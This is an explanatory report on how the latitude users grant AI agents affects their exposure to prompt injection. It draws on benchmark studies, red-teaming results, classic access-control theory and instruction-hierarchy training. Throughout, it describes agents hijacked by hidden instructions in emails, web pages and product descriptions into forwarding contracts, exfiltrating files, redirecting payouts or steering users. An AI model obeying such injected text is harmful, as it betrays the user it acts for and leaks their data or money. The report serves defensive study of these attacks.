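# User-granted latitude and prompt injection exposure in AI agents

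## What latitude and prompt injection are, and why they may be linked

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command shell or an email account. Its latitude is how much the user lets it do without checking with them first. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker adds text to content the agent will read, worded to make the agent act for the attacker. The two may be linked because an agent that acts on its user's wishes without checking may also act on an attacker's instructions without checking. How strong the link is depends on the kind of latitude the user grants.

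Suppose a user asks an email agent either to "draft a reply to this email" or to "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". One message in the inbox contains a sentence, in white text on a white background, asking the agent to send the user's signed contracts to an outside address.

With the narrow wording, the agent reads a single message. If the hidden sentence is in another message, the agent will probably never see it. If it is in this one, forwarding contracts falls outside the request, and the model, or a program checking its actions, could detect the mismatch. With the broad wording, the agent reads the whole inbox and will eventually see the hidden sentence. Forwarding a document that a correspondent wants is also the kind of thing the user asked for, so comparing the action with the request is unlikely to reveal a problem.

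But the agent has the same tools when the request is worded narrowly. If it can open files and send mail, it can forward the contracts during either task once it treats the hidden sentence as an instruction.

### How an agent works

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own machine, handles a request. The program combines standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's message into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a shell command that prints the contents of a file. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for one request, until the model returns a message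 for the user.

Each new prompt begins with the previous one, so the user's request and the text of a fetched file end up in the same sequence, and the model's next decision depends on all of it. Labels mark where each part came from, but they are part of that sequence too, and nothing in the loop itself forces the model to follow them.

### Why hidden instructions can work

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that arrive through retrieved content. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. They found that invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the page with the chatbot in the browser's sidebar. They compared a language model processing untrusted text to a computer running untrusted code.

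Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never interprets data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no such fix, so developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and has no separate channel for commands.

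Developers do train models to give more weight to some sources than to others, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation of why source labels work so poorly. They wrapped identical passages in different labels (user, tool output and so on) and trained a classifier to identify a passage's label from the model's internal activations. When they labelled user-style text as tool output, the classifier still gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88% across four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the text's style outweighed its label.

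The same classifier predicted which attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained a fixed command to send a local file to an outside server, and varied only the wording around the command. Some versions stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file in 2% of cases where the classifier rated the command least user-like, and in 70% where it rated the command most user-like. The probes covered only mid-sized models, and larger ones may separate sources better. The experiment also bears directly on latitude, because the user had asked only for a summary and the damage came from what the agent was able to do.

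### Discretion, approval and reach

"Latitude" covers at least three things that a user can change separately.

Latitude is how much of the action and its details a request leaves for the agent to settle. "Send Anna 40 euros for lunch" leaves almost nothing open, while "pay the attached bill" has the agent take the amount and account number from the bill. The difference matters because an attacker can target those details as well as the choice of tool. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that make the agent call a tool the user never asked for from attacks that make it call the right tool with the attacker's details. A doctored bill is an attack of the second kind, and from outside the resulting payment looks like the task the user set.

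Approval is a check, by a person or a program, that an action must pass before it runs. ChatGPT's agent, for instance, asks the user to confirm before it completes a purchase. Many coding agents let the user choose a permission mode, a setting that controls which actions run without approval. A user who turns confirmations off gives the agent more latitude, even if the request stays the same.

Reach is the set of tools, accounts and data the agent can use. A browser agent that is logged out of every site can look up a bank's opening hours, but one logged in as the user can also move money. According to David C, reach limits the harm an injection can do, because the injection can do no more than an attacker with direct access to the same tools.

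The usual security checklist covers only part of this. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the open security community OWASP, traces the vulnerability in its title to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The first two concern what an agent can reach, and excessive autonomy means that it acts without approval. In OWASP's example, an assistant summarises a mailbox through an extension that can also send mail, so a malicious message can get it to search the inbox and forward what it finds. The remedies are an extension that can only read mail, a read-only login, or requiring the user to press "send", and none of these involves changing the wording of the user's request.

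Concern about this vulnerability has grown. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that practitioners moved it from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 ranking. In OWASP's announcement of the list (2026), its founder Steve Wilson called for enforceable controls on what AI systems can "access, decide and do". The word "decide" comes closer to discretion than anything in the 2025 checklist.

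### OpenAI's advice and the symmetry claim

OpenAI has explicitly linked the wording of a request to the risk of prompt injection. Its *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) advises against asking an agent to review emails and "take whatever action is needed". It also describes a user who asks an agent to respond to the night's emails, one of which leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), about the company's browser with a built-in agent, repeats the email-review example and explains: "Wide latitude makes it easier for hidden or malicious content to influence the agent". OpenAI says this is true even with safeguards in place, and that specific instructions make attacks harder without removing the risk.

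OpenAI offered this as advice to users and gave no figures for it. Neither post compares how often attacks succeed under broad and narrow requests. The December post also recommends limiting logged-in access and reading confirmation requests carefully, so a user who follows all the advice changes the agent's latitude, its access and how carefully they review its actions at the same time.

Its main demonstration involves a narrow request. OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user then asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the planted email while doing this and sent the resignation letter. One staged case cannot show whether narrow requests make this less likely, but it does show that a narrow request is not enough protection on its own.

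The advice rests on a general claim that latitude granted to the user's instructions is also granted to injected ones. This report calls it the symmetry claim. In its strong form, the claim is that every increase in any kind of latitude increases exposure, meaning what an injected instruction can achieve. Greshake and colleagues came close to the strong form in 2023, when they warned that autonomous systems could only amplify the risk of models acting as gatekeepers to other software.

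The weaker, conditional form is that more latitude widens exposure only where neither the agent nor the checks around it can tell whose instruction is being followed. If an agent reliably treated the white-on-white sentence as a stranger's text, its user could let it act freely in the inbox and the attacker would gain nothing. The same would be true if a program outside the model recorded where each piece of data came from (provenance tracking) and prevented a stranger's email from determining where the contracts went.

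If the strong form is true, every convenience makes users less secure, and the only remedy is to grant agents less latitude. If only the conditional form is true, developers can work on separating sources without users having to grant less. For the models that Ye and colleagues probed, the practical advice is much the same under either form, because those models separate sources badly. In Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security says that agents lack clear boundaries both on what they may do and on whose instructions they should follow.

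Exposure can mean either the set of actions an injected instruction could trigger or the expected loss, which weights the harm of each action by the chance that an attacker brings it about. Rewording a broad request as a narrow one may lower the expected loss without changing the set of actions, if it makes the agent less likely to obey injected instructions. OpenAI's advice makes most sense as a claim about expected loss.

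### How researchers measure injection

Much of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment with four simulated workplaces. Each workplace has working tools, dummy data, user tasks and attacker goals. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace and places the injected text where a real attacker could write, such as the body of an email or a web page.

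| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs | An attacker goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (messaging) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

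That makes 629 pairs. The benchmark has since grown to over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent transferred the money or sent the email. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

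AgentDojo's main measure is the attack success rate, the share of task-and-attack pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. An agent that refuses every task would get zero, the best possible score, so AgentDojo also reports how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

In an early test of limiting an agent's reach, Debenedetti and colleagues had an agent running on GPT-4o choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted content, then withheld the rest. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%. The method works when the user asks the agent to read something and the attacker wants it to send something. However, if the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attacker's, as they were in 17% of the task pairs, the method fails.

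An attack success rate is an average over very different requests, tools and attacker goals, and some goals are much more serious than others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested five goals that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but it varied widely between goals. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, as an attacker who can keep sending emails might, the average rose to 80%.

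The choice of attack matters even more. A fixed attack uses the same text against every system, while an adaptive attack changes to suit the defence. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks they had not used during development.

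Ma and colleagues automated the process with a language model that repeatedly rewrites an injection. The model is given only the success rate of each version, not the user's request or any information about the defence. PIGuard, a filter built to detect injected text, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adaptive attacks.

Newer models are still vulnerable to prompt injection, though some resist it far better than others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from 2026, reports on more than 400 people who made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not uniformly safer. A test of the symmetry claim that uses a fixed attack can therefore mislead.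 If the attack is too weak to succeed under either broad or narrow requests, the test may find them equally safe.

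## When more latitude must help an attacker, and when it need not

Computer security researchers encountered a version of this problem long before language models existed, since ordinary programs also take input from people with less power than the program has. The resulting theory explains why giving a program more power usually helps an attacker, and identifies a condition under which it does not.

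### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for computers that several people share. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. The limit applies whatever the cause, so an agent obeying a hidden instruction, like a program with a bug, can do only what its privileges allow.

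This directly supports the symmetry claim for reach, because an agent that cannot send mail cannot forward the contracts. Discretion is less straightforward, because the principle assumes that someone knows what the job is. If the user asks for a reply to one email, a program can work out beforehand that the agent needs that message and the drafts folder. If the user asks for "whatever action is needed", nobody can say in advance which tools the job will take, so the agent needs access to all of them. A broader request therefore also means wider reach in a product that fits the tools to the task.

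Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. They pointed out that this requires a "foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". A mail server identifies the source of all an agent's requests as the user's account, so it cannot distinguish a call that the user's wishes led to from one that a stranger's email led to.

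Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one should be reviewed, and the review may find that the designers have already dealt with the danger. By that standard, an agent's having more power than its task needs is a reason to check for exposure, and the amount of exposure depends on the other safeguards in place.

### Biba's integrity model

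Least privilege limits what a corrupted program can do. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977), written for the US Air Force, deals with how programs become corrupted. Biba gave each piece of data an integrity level based on how much damage its sabotage would cause, and each program a level based largely on how trustworthy its user is.

The best known of Biba's policies is strict integrity. If i(x) is the integrity level of x, its two central rules are:

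- a program s may read data d only if i(s) ≤ i(d);
- a program s may change data d only if i(d) ≤ i(s).

Suppose a program s reads d₁ and then writes to d₂. The rules require i(d₂) ≤ i(s) ≤ i(d₁), so the information cannot end up at a higher level than it started at. This holds however many programs pass the information along, so nothing a stranger wrote can affect highly trusted data.

Under this policy, an agent that can send the user's contracts could not read mail from strangers. The hidden sentence would never reach it, but the agent would also be useless for managing an inbox. Biba acknowledged that strict integrity denies programs access to many things they might need to read.

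Biba also described two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but after each read its level i(s) drops to the data's level i(d) if that is lower. An agent might be able to send contracts until it opens an email from a stranger. Biba called this behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and regain access only through a restart. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, but it must check for itself whether what it reads is sound. Most agents today work under something close to the ring policy and rely on the language model to do this checking.

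The low-water mark has returned in discussions of AI agents. David C recommends an approach from an exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection". When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This counts against the strong form of the symmetry claim. However many powers the user gives such an agent at the start, a stranger who emails it can use only those that remain after it reads the email.

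### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) kept usage statistics in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. So that the compiler could save its statistics, the operating system let it write to any file in that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

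The user had no right to change the billing file. The compiler did, but only because it needed to record statistics in the same directory. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to specify to the operating system which master's authority it was using. Banning certain file names would not have solved this, because new sensitive files kept appearing and some users had good reason to write to that directory. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. To get debugging output, a user gives the compiler a token for the output file, so a user with no right to the billing file cannot direct the output there.

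An agent that obeys an injection is in much the same position. It holds the user's authority over a mailbox, a stranger supplies an address, and the mail server accepts the request because the login is valid. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for this flaw in three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent is authorized to use the particular values in a call, such as an account number. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's standard code ran a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. The code required only that the agent have the tool and that the account number be in a valid format.

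But the analogy with Hardy's compiler has limits. The compiler's programmers knew which part of the code wrote statistics and which part wrote debugging output, and lacked only a way to tell the operating system. An agent has no such division, because one model produces every call. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", unlike a classical confused deputy, which developers can fix.

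*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats a confused deputy attack as one in which a recognised user gets the agent to do something that user has no permission to do. In an indirect prompt injection, by contrast, the instruction comes from a source with no right to instruct the agent at all. An operator can stop a confused deputy attack by checking the user's permissions, but that check does nothing against an indirect prompt injection, because the user being checked is the victim.

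Capabilities also solve less of the problem than Hardy's story suggests. In 2016 Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave what they believed was the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks, and proved that capabilities cannot stop all of them. Capabilities work when the attacker has to supply the target, as the Tymshare user did, but they can fail when the attacker only influences which target the deputy picks. For example, an email with false news about a supplier might lead an agent to pay the wrong one of two suppliers it is authorized to pay.

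Rajani and colleagues proved that provenance tracking, which records where values came from, protects a wider range of programs than capabilities do, and that also recording what influenced the program's choices removes the remaining restrictions. They also showed that freedom from confused deputy attacks is a weaker requirement than full integrity in Biba's tradition. A system might therefore let a stranger's email influence what an agent does without letting the stranger act with the user's authority.

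### The argument in terms of sets

Connecting a new account or turning off a confirmation step expands the set of actions an agent can take without approval. Exposure depends on how much of that set an injected instruction can use.

Suppose the checks around the agent depend only on the action. A filter might block payments above 500 dollars, for example, regardless of who asked for them. If the model will sometimes obey an injection, every action in A is then open to the attacker, including any that the user added for convenience. The strong form of the symmetry claim therefore holds for reach and approval, at least when exposure means the set of possible actions. A better model makes these actions less likely but does not remove any of them from the set.

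If the checks also depend on where an instruction came from, the agent has two sets of permitted actions, one for the user's instructions and one for an outsider's. An email agent might be free to send a document when the user named the recipient, but only to prepare a draft when the address came from an incoming message. If the user later lets it book travel and pay invoices on request, the first set grows while the second still contains only drafts.

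The wording of a request affects A only when the tools or the checks depend on it, as they sometimes do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew the subscription so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits, but renewing a contract is not part of processing invoices, so a check that took the task into account could stop it. If the user had instead asked the agent to keep the invoicing system running, the same check would probably allow the renewal. The greater discretion enlarges A, so an injected instruction to renew the subscription would probably get through too.

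Source-dependent checks are difficult because the source is hard to identify. Siu and colleagues use the example of a command to delete a file, which may be a routine clean-up or an attack depending on who gave it. To tell the two apart, a check must know which piece of text caused the agent to act. The agent does not record this anywhere, so the check would have to infer it from the workings of a neural network. Siu and colleagues therefore define a perfect attribution function as an ideal against which to compare real defences, without claiming that anyone can build one.

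The agent cannot be the authority on this because, as Mellafe Zuvic points out, an injection that corrupts a call can also corrupt any permission the model sets or extends for itself. Mellafe Zuvic's program, ScopeGate, checks each call against lists that a human operator wrote and the model cannot change. It blocked the payout to the attacker's account because that account was not on the list, but it would also block a new account that the user wanted to pay. ScopeGate protects the user by making A smaller, so it does not avoid the trade-off between convenience and exposure. A system that could tell the user's new account from the attacker's would avoid that trade-off.

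An attacker may gain from how an agent uses its actions, even when the set of actions stays fixed. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that recommend products and services on their own initiative. A seller added instructions to its own product description, telling the assistant to favour the product, relate it to whatever the user needed and offer help with the next steps. The seller had no access to the user's data, and the assistant gained no new permissions. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of cases in which users chose the product rose by 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three environments tested. The assistant's possible actions were the same with and without the attack, so counting them would not have revealed the effect. Language models played the users, so the figures may not carry over to people.

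### A simple model of expected loss

The set argument treats a small risk and a large one alike. To compare them, one can multiply five quantities:

expected loss = N × p × q × c × V

N is the number of outside items the agent reads during a task, and p is the chance that an item contains an injection. q is the chance that the agent obeys an injection it reads, and c is the chance that the checks fail to block the resulting action. V is the loss the action would cause, given what the agent can access.

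The numbers in this example are invented. An agent reads 20 emails per task, 1 in 1,000 emails contains an injection, the agent obeys 5% of injections, there is no check (so c = 1), and the attacker can take 1,000 dollars. The expected loss per task is 20 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 1 × 1,000 = 1 dollar. The table shows what happens if the user doubles the amount within reach, for this agent and for one that obeys 0.05% of injections.

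| Injections obeyed | Within reach | Expected loss per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $1,000 | $1.00 |
| 5% | $2,000 | $2.00 |
| 0.05% | $1,000 | $0.01 |
| 0.05% | $2,000 | $0.02 |

Doubling the reach doubles the expected loss for both agents, but this adds a dollar per task for the first and only a cent for the second. Two people reading this table could disagree about the symmetry claim if one looks at the ratio, which is the same for both agents, and the other looks at the added loss, which hardly matters for the second. The added loss is more useful to a user deciding whether a convenience is worth having.

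A user can easily cancel the gain from a safer model by giving the agent more access. If the user of the second agent responds by giving it access to 100,000 dollars, the expected loss returns to 1 dollar.

Each part of latitude affects different quantities. Reach mainly affects V, but a new tool can also bring in more outside text, which raises N, or text from riskier places, which raises p. Approval affects c, and removing a confirmation step sets c to 1 unless another check remains. Discretion most obviously affects N, but it can also raise c if a check compares actions with the request. OpenAI's advice to users suggests that discretion also raises q, but this is the least certain of these effects, and the security theory doesn't settle it.

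One of Mellafe Zuvic's tests shows that an agent's obedience is separate from the checks on its actions. Two inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-Air, ran a simulated payment service and received a message in the style of a business email fraud. Both attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt, so q was 1 and c was 0. The attack success rate would therefore be 100% if it counted attempts but 0% if it counted only completed payments.

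Among other simplifications, the model treats the quantities as independent, though some of them probably rise together. An injection that looks like part of the user's task is more likely to fool both the agent and whoever reviews the action. Suppose half of all injections are crude. The agent never obeys these, and a reviewer would let 10% of them through. The other half are well disguised, and the agent obeys 10% of them while the reviewer lets 90% through. On average, the agent obeys 5% of injections and the reviewer lets 50% through. Multiplying these averages gives a success rate of 2.5%, but the true rate is 4.5%, because the injections the agent obeys are the ones the reviewer usually misses. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, too, a single piece of text steered the assistant and, through it, the simulated user who had the final say.

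Attackers also respond to incentives. If people give their agents access to twice as much money, sending injections becomes more profitable and p may rise. If p doubled along with V, the expected loss in the first example would rise from 1 dollar to 4. If agents almost never obey injections, many attackers may give up, and the loss would then fall by a larger proportion than q.

Multiplying by N counts the full loss again for every successful injection. If the attacker can empty the account only once, the expected loss is V × [1 − (1 − pqc)^N]. With the numbers above, this makes almost no difference (99.95 cents), but for an agent that reads millions of items, the expected loss levels off at V.

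An average also hides how losses are distributed. An expected loss of 1 dollar per task here means a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 dollars. Errors may affect many users at once, since an email that fools a model in one inbox is likely to fool it in others. Some losses can't be measured well in dollars. OpenAI's guide notes that the disclosure of private data is not always reversible, and it advises companies to ask what the worst thing is that an agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision.

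### Rules that limit combinations of powers

Few users or developers can estimate these five quantities. Two widely cited rules of thumb don't require these estimates, because they depend only on which powers an agent has at the same time.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who wants to steal data needs all three, because the untrusted content carries instructions to the agent, the private data is what the attacker steals, and outside communication gets it out. Removing any one sets a factor in the expected-loss formula to zero for this kind of attack. The combination can be hard to notice when a single tool provides all three. For example, a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub let an agent read public bug reports that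 anyone can write, read private code and publish changes.

Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination altogether rather than rely on even a good filter. Some products claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers "very much a failing grade".

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of these powers within a session:

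- processing untrustworthy input;
- access to sensitive systems or private data;
- changing something or communicating externally.

The last item is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments. An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously and requires a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta describes several ways an email assistant could satisfy the rule. It could read mail only from trusted senders, or work in a test environment with no private data. It could also read everything but send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change its powers partway through a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then giving up outside communication before it opens internal systems. This resembles Biba's low-water mark, because the agent loses some of its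 powers after reading untrusted text.

Both rules fit the conditional form of the symmetry claim better than the strong form. If they are right, giving a second power to an agent that has only one adds little risk of the worst outcomes, and that risk comes mainly with the third. Both rules also assume that the model cannot tell whose instructions it is following. Neither depends on how the user words a request, so an agent with all three powers breaks the Rule of Two whether its user asks for one reply or for whatever is needed.

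One objection is that people want agents for tasks that need the whole combination. An assistant that manages an inbox has to read strangers' messages, consult private ones and send replies. Restricting it to trusted senders would exclude much of the mail people want help with. Meta concedes that some "highly sought-after use cases" do not fit the rule, such as agents that run in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. For these, the rule relies on human approval, and Meta itself mentions that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

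This objection shows that the rules have drawbacks, not that the combination is safe. The rules still make sense for agents that cannot tell sources apart. But the drawbacks explain why developers have looked for ways to let agents keep all three powers and make the checks depend on the source instead.

### Predictions that experiments can test

The theory makes different predictions for discretion, approval and reach, and experiments can test each of them.

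- If the checks ignore the source, giving an agent a new tool or removing an approval step should let attackers achieve goals they could not achieve before. The exception is a model that never obeys an injection.
- A broad request should lead to more successful attacks if it makes the agent read more. To find out whether wording also affects obedience, researchers need to make sure the agent reads the same injection under both the broad and the narrow request. If the success rates are then equal, the advice to word requests narrowly works only by limiting what the agent reads.
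- Checks that compare an action with the user's request should catch fewer attacks as the request becomes broader.
- Training a model to resist injections should shrink the added loss from each increase in latitude. Unless obedience falls to zero, it should not change which actions an attacker could trigger.
- Human approval should stop fewer of the injections that fool the agent than of injections in general, because a good disguise works on both.
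- If enforcement depends reliably on the source, attack success should stay level while the user grants more latitude. A rise would mean either that untrusted text is reaching actions by a route the system does not track, or that users are letting the agent take more of the details from outside.

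## Training models to rank instructions by their source

A user can grant an agent more latitude without helping an attacker only if something separates the user's instructions from a stranger's. With an instruction hierarchy, the model makes this distinction. Developers rank the sources of text in the prompt, usually with the system message (standing instructions from the company that runs the product) at the top, the user in the middle and tool outputs at the bottom. They then train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict.

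If this training worked perfectly, an agent would obey "Send the signed contracts to this address" when the user typed it but ignore it in a message the agent opened, and q, the chance that the agent obeys an injection, would be zero. So far, training has lowered q considerably in some models, but not to zero against persistent attackers.

### How the training works

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the method at OpenAI in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They compared the models of the time to a computer that gives every program full control, no matter who wrote it. They trained models on conversations in which a lower-ranked source gives an instruction, each paired with the response the ranking calls for.

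The response a model is trained to give depends on whether the lower-ranked instruction fits the higher-ranked one. For instructions that fit, Wallace and colleagues split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When the lower instruction opposed the higher one or was unrelated to it, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower instruction, or to refuse if it could not sensibly proceed.

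For web pages, the researchers used a simpler rule, that the model should ignore every instruction it finds while browsing or using a tool. They started with examples of a model answering questions using web search. A second language model, rewarded for confusing the first, wrote injections into the search results. The researchers then trained the first model to give its original answer despite the injections.

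Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version that had only ordinary training. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than the browser. Simply describing the ranking in the system message worked much less well. The trained model also refused more of the harmless requests that the researchers had written to look like attacks.

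### IH-Challenge

A later OpenAI project by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, states the ranking as a formula. The roles, from the top, are system, developer, user and tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role. Then, going down the ranks:

- if Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ overlap, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ;
- if they do not overlap, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

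Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If a user asks for the PIN, the model ignores the request because it falls outside the set of responses the system message permits. If a user asks for answers in Spanish, the model complies because the request only narrows that set.

Each training task contains a high-ranked instruction, a gap for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks whether a response obeys the high-ranked instruction. The instructions are easy to follow, such as "output valid JSON", so that a failure reflects poor ranking rather than a hard task. An attacker model fills the gap. It writes a message, receives the response from the current version of the model being trained, and revises the message until it runs out of attempts. The model being trained then receives a reward if its response passes the program's check. The attacks get harder as training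 goes on because the attacker always works against the latest version of the model.

A model could score well on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden, where a refusal counts as a failure. When they left these out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

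They trained GPT-5-Mini this way, with these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Fixed injections resisted, OpenAI's internal agent test | 44% | 100% |
| Injections and conflicts resisted, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which adaptive human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Success per human attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% |
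| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The results with human attackers are more informative than the perfect score on fixed injections. The attackers were 127 paid workers who could refine their attacks, and the bounties usually came to 510 dollars for each combination of model and task type. They made more attempts per task against the trained model (52, compared with 33) but succeeded less often. When Guo and colleagues instead trained an attacker model against the finished version of GPT-5-Mini, the attacker model's success rate climbed steadily.

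The human attackers were trying to break rules like the one about the PIN, so their results may not carry over to agents with tools. If they did, q would fall to about a quarter of its value, but a user would cancel that gain by giving the agent four times as much money to handle.

### Compatible instructions and broad requests

Read literally, the formula can require an agent to follow an injected instruction. Suppose the user asks for a reply to one email, and that email contains the hidden sentence about the contracts. The agent can draft the reply and also forward the contracts, so the two sets of responses overlap and the formula requires the agent to do both.

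The user's request excludes the forwarding only if it means "and do nothing else". Most people would read a narrow request that way. "Take whatever action is needed" cannot mean that, because it allows further actions. More injected instructions are therefore compatible with a broad request, even if the model ranks every source perfectly.

Wallace and colleagues' definition is stricter because it also rejects instructions that are merely unrelated to the higher-priority one. But an emailed request for a document is related to dealing with an inbox, so a broad request from the user weakens this test too. Only their blanket rule for tool outputs removes the problem, because it applies whether or not an instruction in an email fits the user's request.

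The training may still have taught GPT-5-Mini more than the formula covers. The training tasks rewarded the model only for obeying simple high-ranked instructions, yet it resisted all of OpenAI's fixed injections, including ones that told it to send malicious emails.

### Hierarchies with more levels

Three or four ranks are too few for many products. A coding agent may receive guidelines from a company, a project folder, an add-on and the user, all with different authority. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on five levels: the platform's policies, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. Five levels make ten pairs that can conflict. They relate their ranking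 to Biba's integrity model.

Their method builds on direct preference optimization, which shows a model two responses to the same prompt and trains it to favour the better one. Bolliger and Jäger require a larger preference where a violation would be more serious. If level i should win and level j should lose, counting from 0 at the top, the required margin is

δ(i, j) = α × (j − i) × (4 − i), with α = 0.3.

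The margin δ is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 for a tool output that overrides platform policy, but only 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 for one that overrides the user's message, the smallest of all ten pairs. The method improved overall adherence to the ranking and produced half as many unnecessary refusals as the standard version. But because it gives the least weight to conflicts between the user and a tool output, such as a stranger's email, it suits a company protecting its policies better than a user protecting an inbox.

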